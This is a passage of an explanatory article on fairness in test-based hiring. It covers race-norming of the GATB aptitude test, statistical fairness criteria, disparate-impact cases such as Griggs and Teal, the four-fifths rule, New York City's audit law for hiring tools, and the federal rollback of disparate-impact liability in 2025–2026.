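If an office refers everyone at or above the 84th percentile of their own group, people in group A need a raw score of 120 and people in group B need 100. The office then refers 16% of each group. With a common raw cut-off of 120, it would refer 16% of group A and 2% of group B. Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in every group, so referral rates match at any percentile cut-off, as the stronger version of demographic parity requires. The conversion also keeps the order of scores within each group, so it avoids the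 random-assignment loophole.

The real tables covered black applicants, Hispanic applicants and "others", who were mostly white or Asian. Gottfredson reports in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that, for one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Under the previous system, offices set a minimum score and referred people above it at random, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989).

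In practice the referral rates weren't exactly equal. The Service had built its tables from people already working in various jobs, who may differ from the applicants for a particular job. When a review committee tried the tables on 72 groups of workers, using a cut-off that half of the non-minority workers passed, the median pass rate for minority workers was 55%. The committee also said it was deceptive to give applicants percentiles without telling them that the tables differed by race. Employers, too, could easily assume that two people with the same percentile had the same raw score.

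### How well the test predicted performance

Because the Justice Department had threatened to sue over the practice, the Employment Service agreed in 1986 to stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, had examined it. The committee reported in 1989.

The Employment Service had 755 studies comparing workers' test scores with a measure of their performance, usually a supervisor's rating. According to the National Academies' *GATB Validities*, the older studies covered 38,620 workers and the newer ones 38,521. The average correlation between scores and ratings was about 0.25 in the older studies, but in studies since 1972 it was 0.19 for mental and perceptual skills and 0.13 for manual ones. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The National Academies committee never found a convincing explanation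 for the decline. After allowing for unreliable ratings, it estimated an average correlation of about 0.30, with 90% of jobs between 0.20 and 0.40. The Service's technical reports had put the figure at 0.50 or more, mainly because they made larger corrections and used only the older studies.

A correlation of 0.30 is useful but modest. Someone at the 16th percentile of all test-takers has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, and someone at the 84th has a 62% chance.

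The racial gap in job performance was also much smaller than the gap in test scores. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* describes a 1986 review of 53 studies in which race correlated at about 0.2 with job performance. For two groups of equal size, that correlation corresponds to a performance gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with a gap of one standard deviation in test scores.

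Even an unbiased test would produce this difference. If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance, people who differ by one standard deviation on the test should differ by an average of only 0.3 standard deviations in job performance. The committee checked for bias in 72 studies, each with at least 50 black and 50 non-minority workers. A single formula for predicting performance from scores tended to overestimate black workers' performance slightly, typically by between 0.05 and 0.18 standard deviations, with the largest errors at high scores. However, the average correlation between scores and performance was lower for black workers (0.12) than for non-minority workers (0.19).

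These findings depend on supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. Across 74 studies, white raters placed the average white worker above 64% of black workers, while black raters placed the average black worker above 67% of white workers. But the 1986 review found nearly equal racial gaps in ratings and in objective measures such as output and accidents, so biased ratings are unlikely to fully explain the findings.

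### Capable people whom the test would exclude

The committee defended score adjustment even though it had found no bias against black workers in the test's predictions. It based its argument on how likely an office is to refer people who would do the job equally well.

Suppose group B averages one standard deviation below group A on the test, which has a correlation of 0.3 with job performance in both groups. Group B then averages 0.3 standard deviations lower in job performance. A person in group B who would perform as well as the average worker in group A is therefore 0.3 standard deviations above group B's average performance. Because the correlation is only 0.3, such people score on average 0.09 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.3) above group B's average on the test. Their average score is therefore 0.91 standard deviations below that of equally good workers in group A.

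If the office refers everyone who scores above group A's average, a person in group A with this level of ability has a 50% chance of referral, while an equally able person in group B has a 17% chance. Because the test is imperfect, some capable people score badly. The office passes over these people regardless of race, but a group with lower average scores contains more of them.

The committee's formula equalises the chances of equally good workers by adding (1 − r²) × m to each score in group B, where r is the correlation and m is the gap in average scores. In the example, this adds 0.91 standard deviations. Within-group percentiles in effect add the whole standard deviation, which is slightly too much and gives the capable person in group B a 54% chance. The committee considered the difference negligible and slightly preferred percentiles because they are easier to use.

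This is an argument for something close to equalized odds, since the aim is for people with the same job performance to have the same chances. It supports demographic parity only because the test is weak. When base rates differ, only a lottery satisfies both criteria exactly, but a test with a correlation of 0.3 is close enough to a lottery to nearly satisfy both. If the correlation were 0.9, the committee's formula would close only 19% of the score gap. With a perfect test, the formula would make no adjustment, while within-group percentiles would still equalise referral rates.

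### The carpenters

The committee illustrated its case with a study of 91 white and 45 black carpenters. It used arbitrary cut-offs to classify them as good or poor workers and as passing or failing the test. Gottfredson, who opposed score adjustment, used the same study to argue against the committee, simulating what would happen if the adjustment gave good workers in both groups about the same pass rate.

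| | White | Black, raw scores | Black, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 91 | 45 | 45 |
| Good workers | 71 | 16 | 16 |
| Passed the test | 69 | 13 | 31 |
| Good workers who passed | 60 | 8 | 14 |
| Poor workers who passed | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| **True positive rate** | 85% | 50% | 88% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 17% | 59% |
| **Precision** | 87% | 62% | 45% |

With raw scores, half of the good black carpenters fail the test, compared with 15% of the good white ones. Poor white carpenters are also much more likely to pass than poor black ones. An employer who looks only at carpenters who passed would see the opposite pattern, because 38% of the black ones are poor workers, compared with 13% of the white ones. The committee presented both descriptions, which are both correct.

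The adjustment lets six more good black carpenters and 12 more poor ones pass. The share of black carpenters whom the test classifies correctly falls from 71% to 58%. Gottfredson objects that the committee emphasised the extra good carpenters who pass and largely ignored the other effects, which is a fair complaint about this example.

But the carpenters are an unusual case. The shares of good workers, 78% and 36%, imply a performance gap of more than one standard deviation, nearly three times the typical gap in the 1986 review. In the earlier example, where the groups' job performance differs by only 0.3 standard deviations, about 43% of the additional people referred from group B would perform better than the average worker in group A. That is about four below-average workers for every three above-average ones, a more typical ratio than the carpenters' two poor workers for each good one.

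### What adjustment costs the employer

The National Academies committee compared several ways of referring applicants. In its main scenario, 30% of applicants belong to a minority group that averages 0.9 standard deviations lower on the test. The scenario also assumes that the test predicts equally well for everyone and that the office refers 20% of majority applicants.

| Rule | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with performance |
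|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4% | 0.22 |
| Within-group percentiles | 20% | 0.20 |
| The committee's formula | 19% | 0.20 |

The old system of random referral above a minimum score did much worse. Its correlation with job performance was 0.13 or 0.09, depending on the minimum, and it still produced very unequal referral rates. Most of the loss in correlation came from ignoring score differences among people who had passed.

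In this scenario, if an office refers the top 20% of all applicants by raw score, those referred will perform about 0.30 standard deviations better than the average applicant. With within-group percentiles, the advantage is about 0.28. The loss is larger if the test overestimates minority applicants' performance, as it seemed to. In the committee's second scenario, which includes this error, within-group percentiles lower the correlation between scores and job performance from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee considered such a drop trivial if an employer accepts one applicant in three, but important if there are 10 or 20 good candidates for each job.

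It recommended a compromise that would refer everyone who qualified by either raw score or percentile. In its example, an employer with two jobs asks to see four people. Ranking by raw score would refer three white applicants and one black applicant, and ranking by percentile would refer one white applicant and three black applicants. The combined list contains three of each, and the employer still has to choose two of the six to hire.

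The committee rejected another approach, the "Golden Rule" procedure, named after an insurance company that sued over a licensing exam. Test designers using it favour questions on which black and white candidates do about equally well. In Illinois, this reduced the gap in scores only modestly. The committee concluded that the procedure would also make the test less accurate, because designers would choose questions for reasons other than how well they measured ability.

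### The case against adjustment, and the ban

William Bradford Reynolds, who headed the Justice Department's civil rights division, regarded within-group scoring as intentional racial discrimination. The objection is that when two people have the same raw score and the same expected performance, an office will refer one of them because of race. A capable white applicant who tests badly gets no help, although the test has underestimated that person too.

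Gottfredson adds that the adjustment is poorly targeted at the people it is supposed to help. Every black and Hispanic applicant receives it, and because offices refer from the top of the list, the highest scorers benefit first. The capable low scorers the committee worried about may still miss out. The committee could answer that nobody knows which low scorers are capable, so the only option is to improve the whole group's chances. That is true, but the same reasoning applies equally to low scorers in other groups.

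The reply to this has to be moral. The committee held that the burden of an inadequate test should not fall most heavily on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination". Statistics can show who bears the burden, but not that a member of such a group has a stronger claim than a white applicant with the same score. Gottfredson is right that the committee went too far when it said that selection errors provided scientific grounds for adjustment, but her own preference for ranking people by predicted performance is also a value judgement.

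Critics also accused the committee of underestimating the test's correlation with job performance, which would make the adjustment's drawbacks look smaller and the need for it greater. An underestimate would have a limited effect on the adjustment, because even with a correlation of 0.5, the committee's formula would close 75% of the score gap. Researchers still disagree about the correlation for mental ability tests in general. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) estimates 0.22 from studies in this century, compared with earlier estimates of 0.31 and 0.51. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023) replies that low correlations with supervisors' ratings leave out how ability helps people acquire job knowledge.

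The Employment Service had anticipated a further objection, that ranking within groups would reduce productivity. It knew that raw scores would give employers better workers, but it feared that few would use a test that excluded so many minority applicants, since unequal selection rates could expose employers to lawsuits. It expected an adjusted test to be better for the economy than whatever employers would use instead.

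Congress ended the practice with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which banned adjusting employment test scores on the basis of race, ethnicity or sex. The committee's idea of fairness had appeared in the legislative record of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. According to Gottfredson, sponsors of the 1991 bill accepted the ban under pressure, as they struggled to deny that the bill would impose quotas.

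The ban on within-group scoring did not narrow the gap in scores, and employers who still wanted similar selection rates turned to cruder methods. One was banding, which treats scores as tied if the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The employer then chooses among the tied applicants, either at random or by giving preference to minority applicants. On the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a common band is 0.96 standard deviations wide, almost as wide as the racial gap in average scores. Gottfredson, who dislikes both methods, acknowledges that within-group scoring reduces accuracy less than any other race-conscious way of equalising rates.

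### Rules that allow for different base rates

Within-group percentiles equalise referral rates regardless of how the groups perform on the job. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed a rule that takes performance into account. According to *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a set of course notes, it requires groups' selection rates to be in proportion to their success rates:

selection rate in A ÷ base rate in A = selection rate in B ÷ base rate in B

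Suppose success means performing at least as well as the average worker in group A, and group B's job performance averages 0.4 standard deviations lower. Then 50% of group A and about 34% of group B would succeed. If an office refers 20% of group A, Thorndike's rule requires it to refer about 14% of group B. Demographic parity requires 20%, and ranking by raw scores would give about 3% if the score gap is one standard deviation. For the carpenters, 16 black workers would pass under Thorndike's rule, compared with 13 under raw scores and 31 in Gottfredson's simulation.

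Thorndike's rule avoids one of the main objections to demographic parity. A bank that lends to exactly the people who will repay has selection rates equal to its base rates, so the ratio of selection rate to base rate is 1 in both groups. But the rule still allows random selection within a group. When base rates are equal, it is the same as demographic parity, so the employer who chose carefully in group A and drew lots in group B satisfies it. The ratio is the same for both groups because it always equals the true positive rate divided by precision, and careless selection lowers both in the same proportion. In the interview example, this is 36% ÷ 90% for group A and 20% ÷ 50% for group B, or 0.4 in both cases.

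In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a similar rule for scores, called base rate tracking. As restated in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024), it requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their expected base rates. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, their average scores should differ by 20 points. Eva also allows a version that uses ratios. Both versions prohibit exaggerating or hiding a difference between groups. Within-group percentiles average 50 in every group, so if an employer read them as predictions, they would break the rule by hiding any difference in base rates.

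*Reevaluating COMPAS* explains that Eva considered a weak form of calibration insufficient for fairness. It requires only that a given score go with the same success rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. Suppose that in each group, 60% of people who score 90 are qualified, as are 20% of people who score 10. If three-quarters of group A and one-quarter of group B score 90, and the rest score 10, the base rates are 50% and 30%, but the average scores are 70 and 30. The gap between the average scores is twice the gap between the base rates, and base rate tracking detects this mismatch.

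Full calibration, in which, for example, 90% of people who score 90 are qualified, guarantees base rate tracking. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that base rate tracking is strictly weaker. For example, adding five points to everyone's score destroys calibration but leaves the difference between the groups' average scores unchanged.

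Like calibration, base rate tracking allows an employer to give everyone in group B the same score. Eva discusses a related case, in which someone swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member of the same group. The swap doesn't change the group's average, so it doesn't affect whether the criterion is met. Eva replies that the swap is unfair to an individual but not necessarily to the group. He proposes base rate tracking as a necessary condition for fairness, not a sufficient one.

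This is less convincing if the swaps affect a large part of group B and none of group A. The groups then differ, because qualified people in group B have worse chances than qualified people in group A. Eva recommends adding other criteria to detect such cases, including equal false positive and false negative rates. But Stewart and colleagues prove that, outside trivial cases, no score can satisfy base rate tracking and both of these conditions. An auditor can treat unequal error rates as warning signs but can't generally require all three conditions.

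### When a test measures one group less precisely

A test can also be less precise for one group than for another, even if it is right on average for both. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) shows that the effect of demographic parity on the quality of the people selected then depends on whether the employer accounts for the difference in precision.

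Suppose two equally large groups have the same distribution of true ability, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. An employer measures ability perfectly in one group. In the other, random errors double the standard deviation of the scores to 20. The employer hires 10% of all applicants.

| How the employer chooses | Hired from the precisely measured group | Hired from the noisily measured group | Average ability of those hired |
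|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, ignoring group | 2.9% | 17.1% | 109.6 |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 10% | 113.2 |
| Highest expected ability, allowing for noise | 17.1% | 2.9% | 114.4 |

An employer who takes all scores at face value hires mostly from the group with noisier scores, because errors produce more very high scores there. Many of these people scored high by luck. Under demographic parity, the employer replaces some of them with people from the other group whose high scores reflect real ability, so the average ability of those hired rises.

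An employer who knows about the noise discounts the unreliable scores. In the noisy group, a score of 120 implies an expected ability of only 105, since three-quarters of the variation in scores is error. This employer hires very few people from that group. Under demographic parity, it must hire more of them, which slightly lowers the expected ability of its hires. Parity can never raise that expected ability, because the employer already makes the best use of the available information, but Emelianov and colleagues prove a limit on how much parity can lower it.

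They also prove that when ability has the same distribution in both groups and the test is right on average for each, demographic parity never lowers the quality of hires compared with taking scores at face value, whatever share of applicants the employer selects. If the employer selects more than half of applicants, the hiring pattern reverses, because noise also produces more very low scores. The guarantee can fail when the groups differ in average ability or the test systematically underestimates one of them, although parity still helps under some conditions.

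Requiring equal selection rates can reduce the number of minority candidates hired. If an employer has little experience of judging these candidates but trusts its impressions equally for everyone, it may hire too many of them without a parity rule. Emelianov and colleagues think an employer with so little experience is more likely to discount its uncertain impressions, in which case parity helps the minority. They consider taking scores at face value more typical of college admissions based on standardised tests, where the rules may forbid using group membership.

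The GATB was also less informative about one group, but it doesn't fit their simplest case. Black workers' scores were much lower on average than white workers' scores and no more spread out. The committee also found that raw scores slightly overestimated black workers' performance. Equal referral rates therefore probably lowered the average performance of the people referred slightly. They would have raised it only if the supervisors' ratings had greatly understated what black workers could do.

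## US hiring law: unequal selection rates as a reason to investigate

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned adjusted test scores and wrote into statute the doctrine of disparate impact, which had already made employers nervous about unequal selection rates. Under this doctrine, an employer can break the law by using a neutral-looking practice that excludes one group more than another, even unintentionally, unless the practice is related to the job. The doctrine belongs to Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Title VII also prohibits disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait.

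Under disparate-impact law, a large gap in selection rates between groups is a reason to make the employer justify its practice. The law doesn't require equal rates, and a real difference in qualifications can be a complete justification.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971, in a case about a power station in North Carolina. Until Title VII took effect in July 1965, Duke Power had employed black workers there only in the labour department, where every job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. The company already required a high-school diploma for the better departments, and on the day the law took effect it added two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of black men in the state had finished high school. In another case involving the same tests, 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates passed.

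The lower courts had found that the company didn't intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled for the black employees. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", and the company hadn't shown that either requirement was related to performance in the jobs. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule were still doing well in those departments.

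### The four-fifths rule

*Griggs* set no threshold for how large a gap had to be. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. If an employer hires 30% of black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6, which is below the threshold. If the employer had hired 40% of black applicants, the ratio would be exactly 0.8, and the agencies would generally not regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

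The ratio of selection rates is unreliable when numbers are small. With 10 applicants from each group, selection rates of 30% and 50% mean three hires and five, a difference that chance easily produces. With 100 from each group, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Comparing several groups makes false alarms more likely. If five groups each have 50 applicants, and every applicant has the same 30% chance of being hired, at least one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the highest rate more than 90% of the time.

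The Guidelines therefore allow agencies to disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers. They also allow agencies to act on a gap that passes the four-fifths test but is too large and consistent to be luck. With 1,000 applicants from each group, selection rates of 90% and 80% give a ratio of 0.89, which passes the test, but a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

### How an employer can justify a gap

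The 1991 statute divides a disparate-impact case into three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the office that advises the US government on the law, describes them as follows:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
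3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The law differs from demographic parity at the second step. The employer in the earlier example knows exactly which applicants are qualified, and hires the 50 qualified people in group A and the 30 in group B. This violates demographic parity and, with a ratio of 0.6, also fails the four-fifths rule. But the employer's screen measures only the ability to do the job, so it has a complete defence. The third step doesn't change this result. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the employer would have to hire at least 10 unqualified people from group B or turn away 13 qualified people from group A, and neither alternative would be equally effective.

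Real screens are much less accurate, so the third step matters more for them. Suppose a written test of mechanical knowledge predicts performance moderately well and passes 50% of group A and 30% of group B. If a hands-on trial predicts performance just as well, costs no more, and passes 50% of group A and 42% of group B, an employer who insists on the written test can lose the case even though the test is valid.

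The second step can also show that a requirement is too high. If a warehouse requires applicants to lift 40 kg when its heaviest box weighs 25 kg, it can't justify excluding people who can lift 30 kg. Lowering the requirement might raise the pass rates to 95% of men and 80% of women, a ratio of 0.84. Women would still fail four times as often as men, but the four-fifths rule doesn't detect this because it compares pass rates.

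The law is less clear about how good a screen has to be. The statute doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity", and much of the current dispute is about what those two phrases mean. The Guidelines call for a validation study, which might show that scores correlate with job performance or that a test contains a fair sample of the work. The Employment Service's aptitude test had hundreds of such studies, and experts still disagreed about what its modest correlations justified.

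### A biased test with balanced final numbers

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a Connecticut state agency that had promoted Black candidates to supervisor at a higher rate than white candidates. Candidates first had to pass a written test, and the agency then promoted some of those who passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
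| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed the test | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

The test failed the four-fifths rule, but black candidates ended up with a higher promotion rate than white candidates because the agency promoted 42% of the black candidates who passed and only 17% of the white ones. Four black employees who had failed the test sued. They had already been doing the supervisor's job provisionally for almost two years.

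The agency argued that its final results excused the test. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer can't make up for excluding people with an unjustified test by treating other members of their group well. The decision was stricter than the Guidelines, under which federal agencies usually took no action if the whole process had no adverse impact.

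Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that because disparate-impact claims depend on group statistics, it made little sense to ignore the group's final result. He also predicted that employers who couldn't afford to validate their tests might adopt quotas. Powell had a point about the logic, but the majority's rule better protects capable people. A demographic parity check on promotions alone would have shown no disadvantage to black candidates, even though the test may have eliminated people who had already shown they could do the work.

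*Teal* closes part of the random-assignment loophole, because an employer can't defend an arbitrary barrier by balancing the overall selection rates afterward. But a disparate-impact claim still requires the rates to differ at some stage. If an employer reads group A's applications carefully and draws group B's by lot, and both groups have a 20% chance of an interview, there is no difference in rates to challenge. Rejected applicants from group B would have to allege disparate treatment instead, and they would have a strong case, because the employer deliberately used a worse method for their group.

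Suppose an employer applies a screening model trained on too little data from group B to everyone in the same way, and the pass rates happen to match. Neither a disparate-impact claim nor a disparate-treatment claim easily fits the complaint of group B's qualified applicants, because there is no gap in selection rates and the employer does not intend to discriminate.

### Berkeley and conditional parity

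An overall gap in selection rates sometimes disappears when people compare applicants in similar situations. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes, so the women's rate was about 0.78 times the men's. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell analysed these admissions in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). The figures for the six largest departments illustrate their findings.

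| Department | Men who applied | Share admitted | Women who applied | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| **All six** | **2,691** | **45%** | **1,835** | **30%** |

Across the six departments combined, the ratio of women's admission rate to men's is 0.68, but women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four departments and at an only slightly lower rate in the other two. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants, compared with 7% of the women. If every department had admitted women at the same rate as men, 555 women would have been admitted, compared with the actual 557.

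Conditional parity, or conditional demographic parity, is the requirement that selection rates be equal among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, L:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, L = l) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, L = l) for every value l

At Berkeley, L is the department. The admissions came close to satisfying this condition, although they clearly violated ordinary demographic parity.

Whether a comparison should take department into account depends on whom the complaint is against. Each department made its own decisions and couldn't control who applied elsewhere, so comparing applicants within departments is the right way to judge admissions committees. The university had more control, since it could influence how many places each department offered. Bickel and colleagues thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Anyone asking whether women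 had an equal chance of graduate study has a reason to look at the overall gap.

Even within a department, admission rates can be misleading. In department A, women had a much higher admission rate than men. The counts are consistent with the committee favouring women, but also with the department having a reputation that discouraged all but the strongest women from applying.

A badly chosen condition can hide the barrier that people are complaining about. Suppose Duke Power had compared only the black and white applicants who had a diploma and had passed both tests. Their selection rates might have been equal, even though the diploma and test requirements kept black workers out.

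Disparate-impact law can be read as a form of conditional parity in which the employer must prove that the condition is legitimate. For example, an employer may select diploma-holders at a higher rate if a diploma matters for the job. The Supreme Court applied a similar idea to statistical evidence in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989). Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had pointed out that most unskilled workers there were nonwhite and most of the others were white. The Court held that this comparison proved little, because the people in unskilled jobs weren't necessarily qualified for the skilled ones.

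### From rule of thumb to design constraint

Companies that sell hiring software have treated the four-fifths rule more like a target. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy, 2020) examined the public claims of 18 vendors whose products assess applicants through questionnaires, games or recorded video interviews. Several vendors said they check their models against the rule and change those that fail. A vendor typically trains a model on a client's current employees, compares its selection rates across demographic groups in a test sample, removes the inputs that contribute most to any gap, and retrains the model until every ratio is at least 0.8.

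Removing an input that adds to the gap but little to the accuracy produces the kind of alternative that the third step of a lawsuit is meant to find. The vendor uses race and sex to develop the model but not to score applicants, so two people who give the same answers get the same score.

Treating the rule as a fixed constraint, however, removes the second step. A vendor that refused to sell any model with a ratio below 0.8 would reject even the perfect screen, although the employer could defend it in court. The vendor might instead sell a model that passes the rule but predicts performance badly. Raghavan and colleagues warn that a model with equal selection rates can still predict performance better for one group than for another.

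An employer may also get a different ratio from the one the vendor measured for the same software, because the ratio depends on the share of applicants the employer advances. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If an employer advances the top half of all applicants, it takes 54% of one group and 46% of the other, a ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. If it advances the top 5%, the ratio falls to about 0.66, which fails the rule.

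### New York City's audit law

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool before using it. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group rate, comparing groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so the results may not show a larger gap among the top candidates.

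The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure may help someone sue under Title VII. The audit does not have to test whether the tool predicts job performance, so it provides evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact case but not the second.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that says a recruiter makes the final choice can conclude that it has nothing to publish.

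The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

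Several of the changes that followed concern Title VI, which prohibits discrimination in programmes that receive federal money and isn't mainly about hiring. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in a rule that took effect on 11 June 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services followed on 24 July with a rule that took effect at once and, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions From Title VI Regulations*, skipped the usual public comment period. These departments could act alone because the Supreme Court had said in 2001 that Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination, so liability for disparate impact existed only in their regulations.

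The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with consumer protection and some lending, announced on 7 August 2026 that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies".

The EEOC stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*), and its chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether its disparate-impact rules were constitutional. On 9 June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that they were not. On 21 July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their workers, which it had collected since 1966 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic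 data collection after 60 years*). In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but such dates are often delayed. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC sent the proposed rescission to the White House, and it was under review there in October 2026. The plan applies only to the EEOC's own use of the Guidelines, so the other agencies that adopted them can keep them.

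### Whether the law makes employers decide by race

The government's main argument is about incentives. It says that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, and that proving a requirement is necessary can be slow and expensive. It concludes that an employer's safest course is to equalize selection rates across groups, which means making decisions because of race. The FTC quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who had not had to pay the $10,000 she promised to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group.

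The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as an example. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant. Of the candidates, 25 of 43 who were white and 6 of 19 who were black passed, so the pass rate for black candidates was 0.54 times the rate for white candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well on the exam sued for disparate treatment and won.

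*Ricci* supports the government's account of the incentive, but it also shows that the law already limited how employers could respond to it, so an employer that understood the law would keep a good exam. The Supreme Court held that a low ratio alone didn't justify discarding the city's exam. The city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case, and it had none, because the exam was job-related and nobody had shown that the city had refused an equally valid alternative.

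The Employment Service's worry about lawsuits and software vendors' use of the four-fifths rule as a target also suggest that the pressure is real. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral action intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts accept that view, a vendor that removes an input to raise the ratio of selection rates could be sued for it, even though it scores every applicant by the same formula.

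Civil rights advocates reply that disparate-impact law applies to hiring requirements, not to the racial make-up of the workforce. An employer with unequal selection rates can keep a requirement by showing that it measures something the job needs. If the employer can't show this, advocates argue, the requirement excludes capable people for no good reason, and removing it helps capable applicants of every race. White applicants without a diploma also benefited when Duke Power had to drop its diploma rule. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, adds that AI hiring tools can contain unintended biases, which are hard to challenge under a law that covers only intentional discrimination.

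This reply is strongest when the employer can validate its screen at a reasonable cost. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items that the Guidelines require for documenting one common kind of validation study, and 19 and 25 for two others. A small firm might well prefer to equalize its selection rates rather than pay for such a study. But simpler standards of proof would also reduce that pressure, and employers would still have to check whether their screens work.

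The government's solution goes much further. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that common requirements are job-related, so an employer would only have to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would also need firm proof that the practice caused the gap and that an alternative would work just as well at no greater cost. On this reading, disparate impact is a way to detect hidden intent to discriminate, and a useless requirement adopted without that intent would usually survive if it had any plausible link to the job.

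The list of requirements presumed to be job-related includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, the two that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel reconciles its view with the case by pointing to signs of intent, such as the station's segregated jobs and the timing of the company's tests. Those facts are suspicious, but the proposed reading explains the result in *Griggs* better than it explains the reasoning, because the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent and still ruled against it.

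### What remains in force

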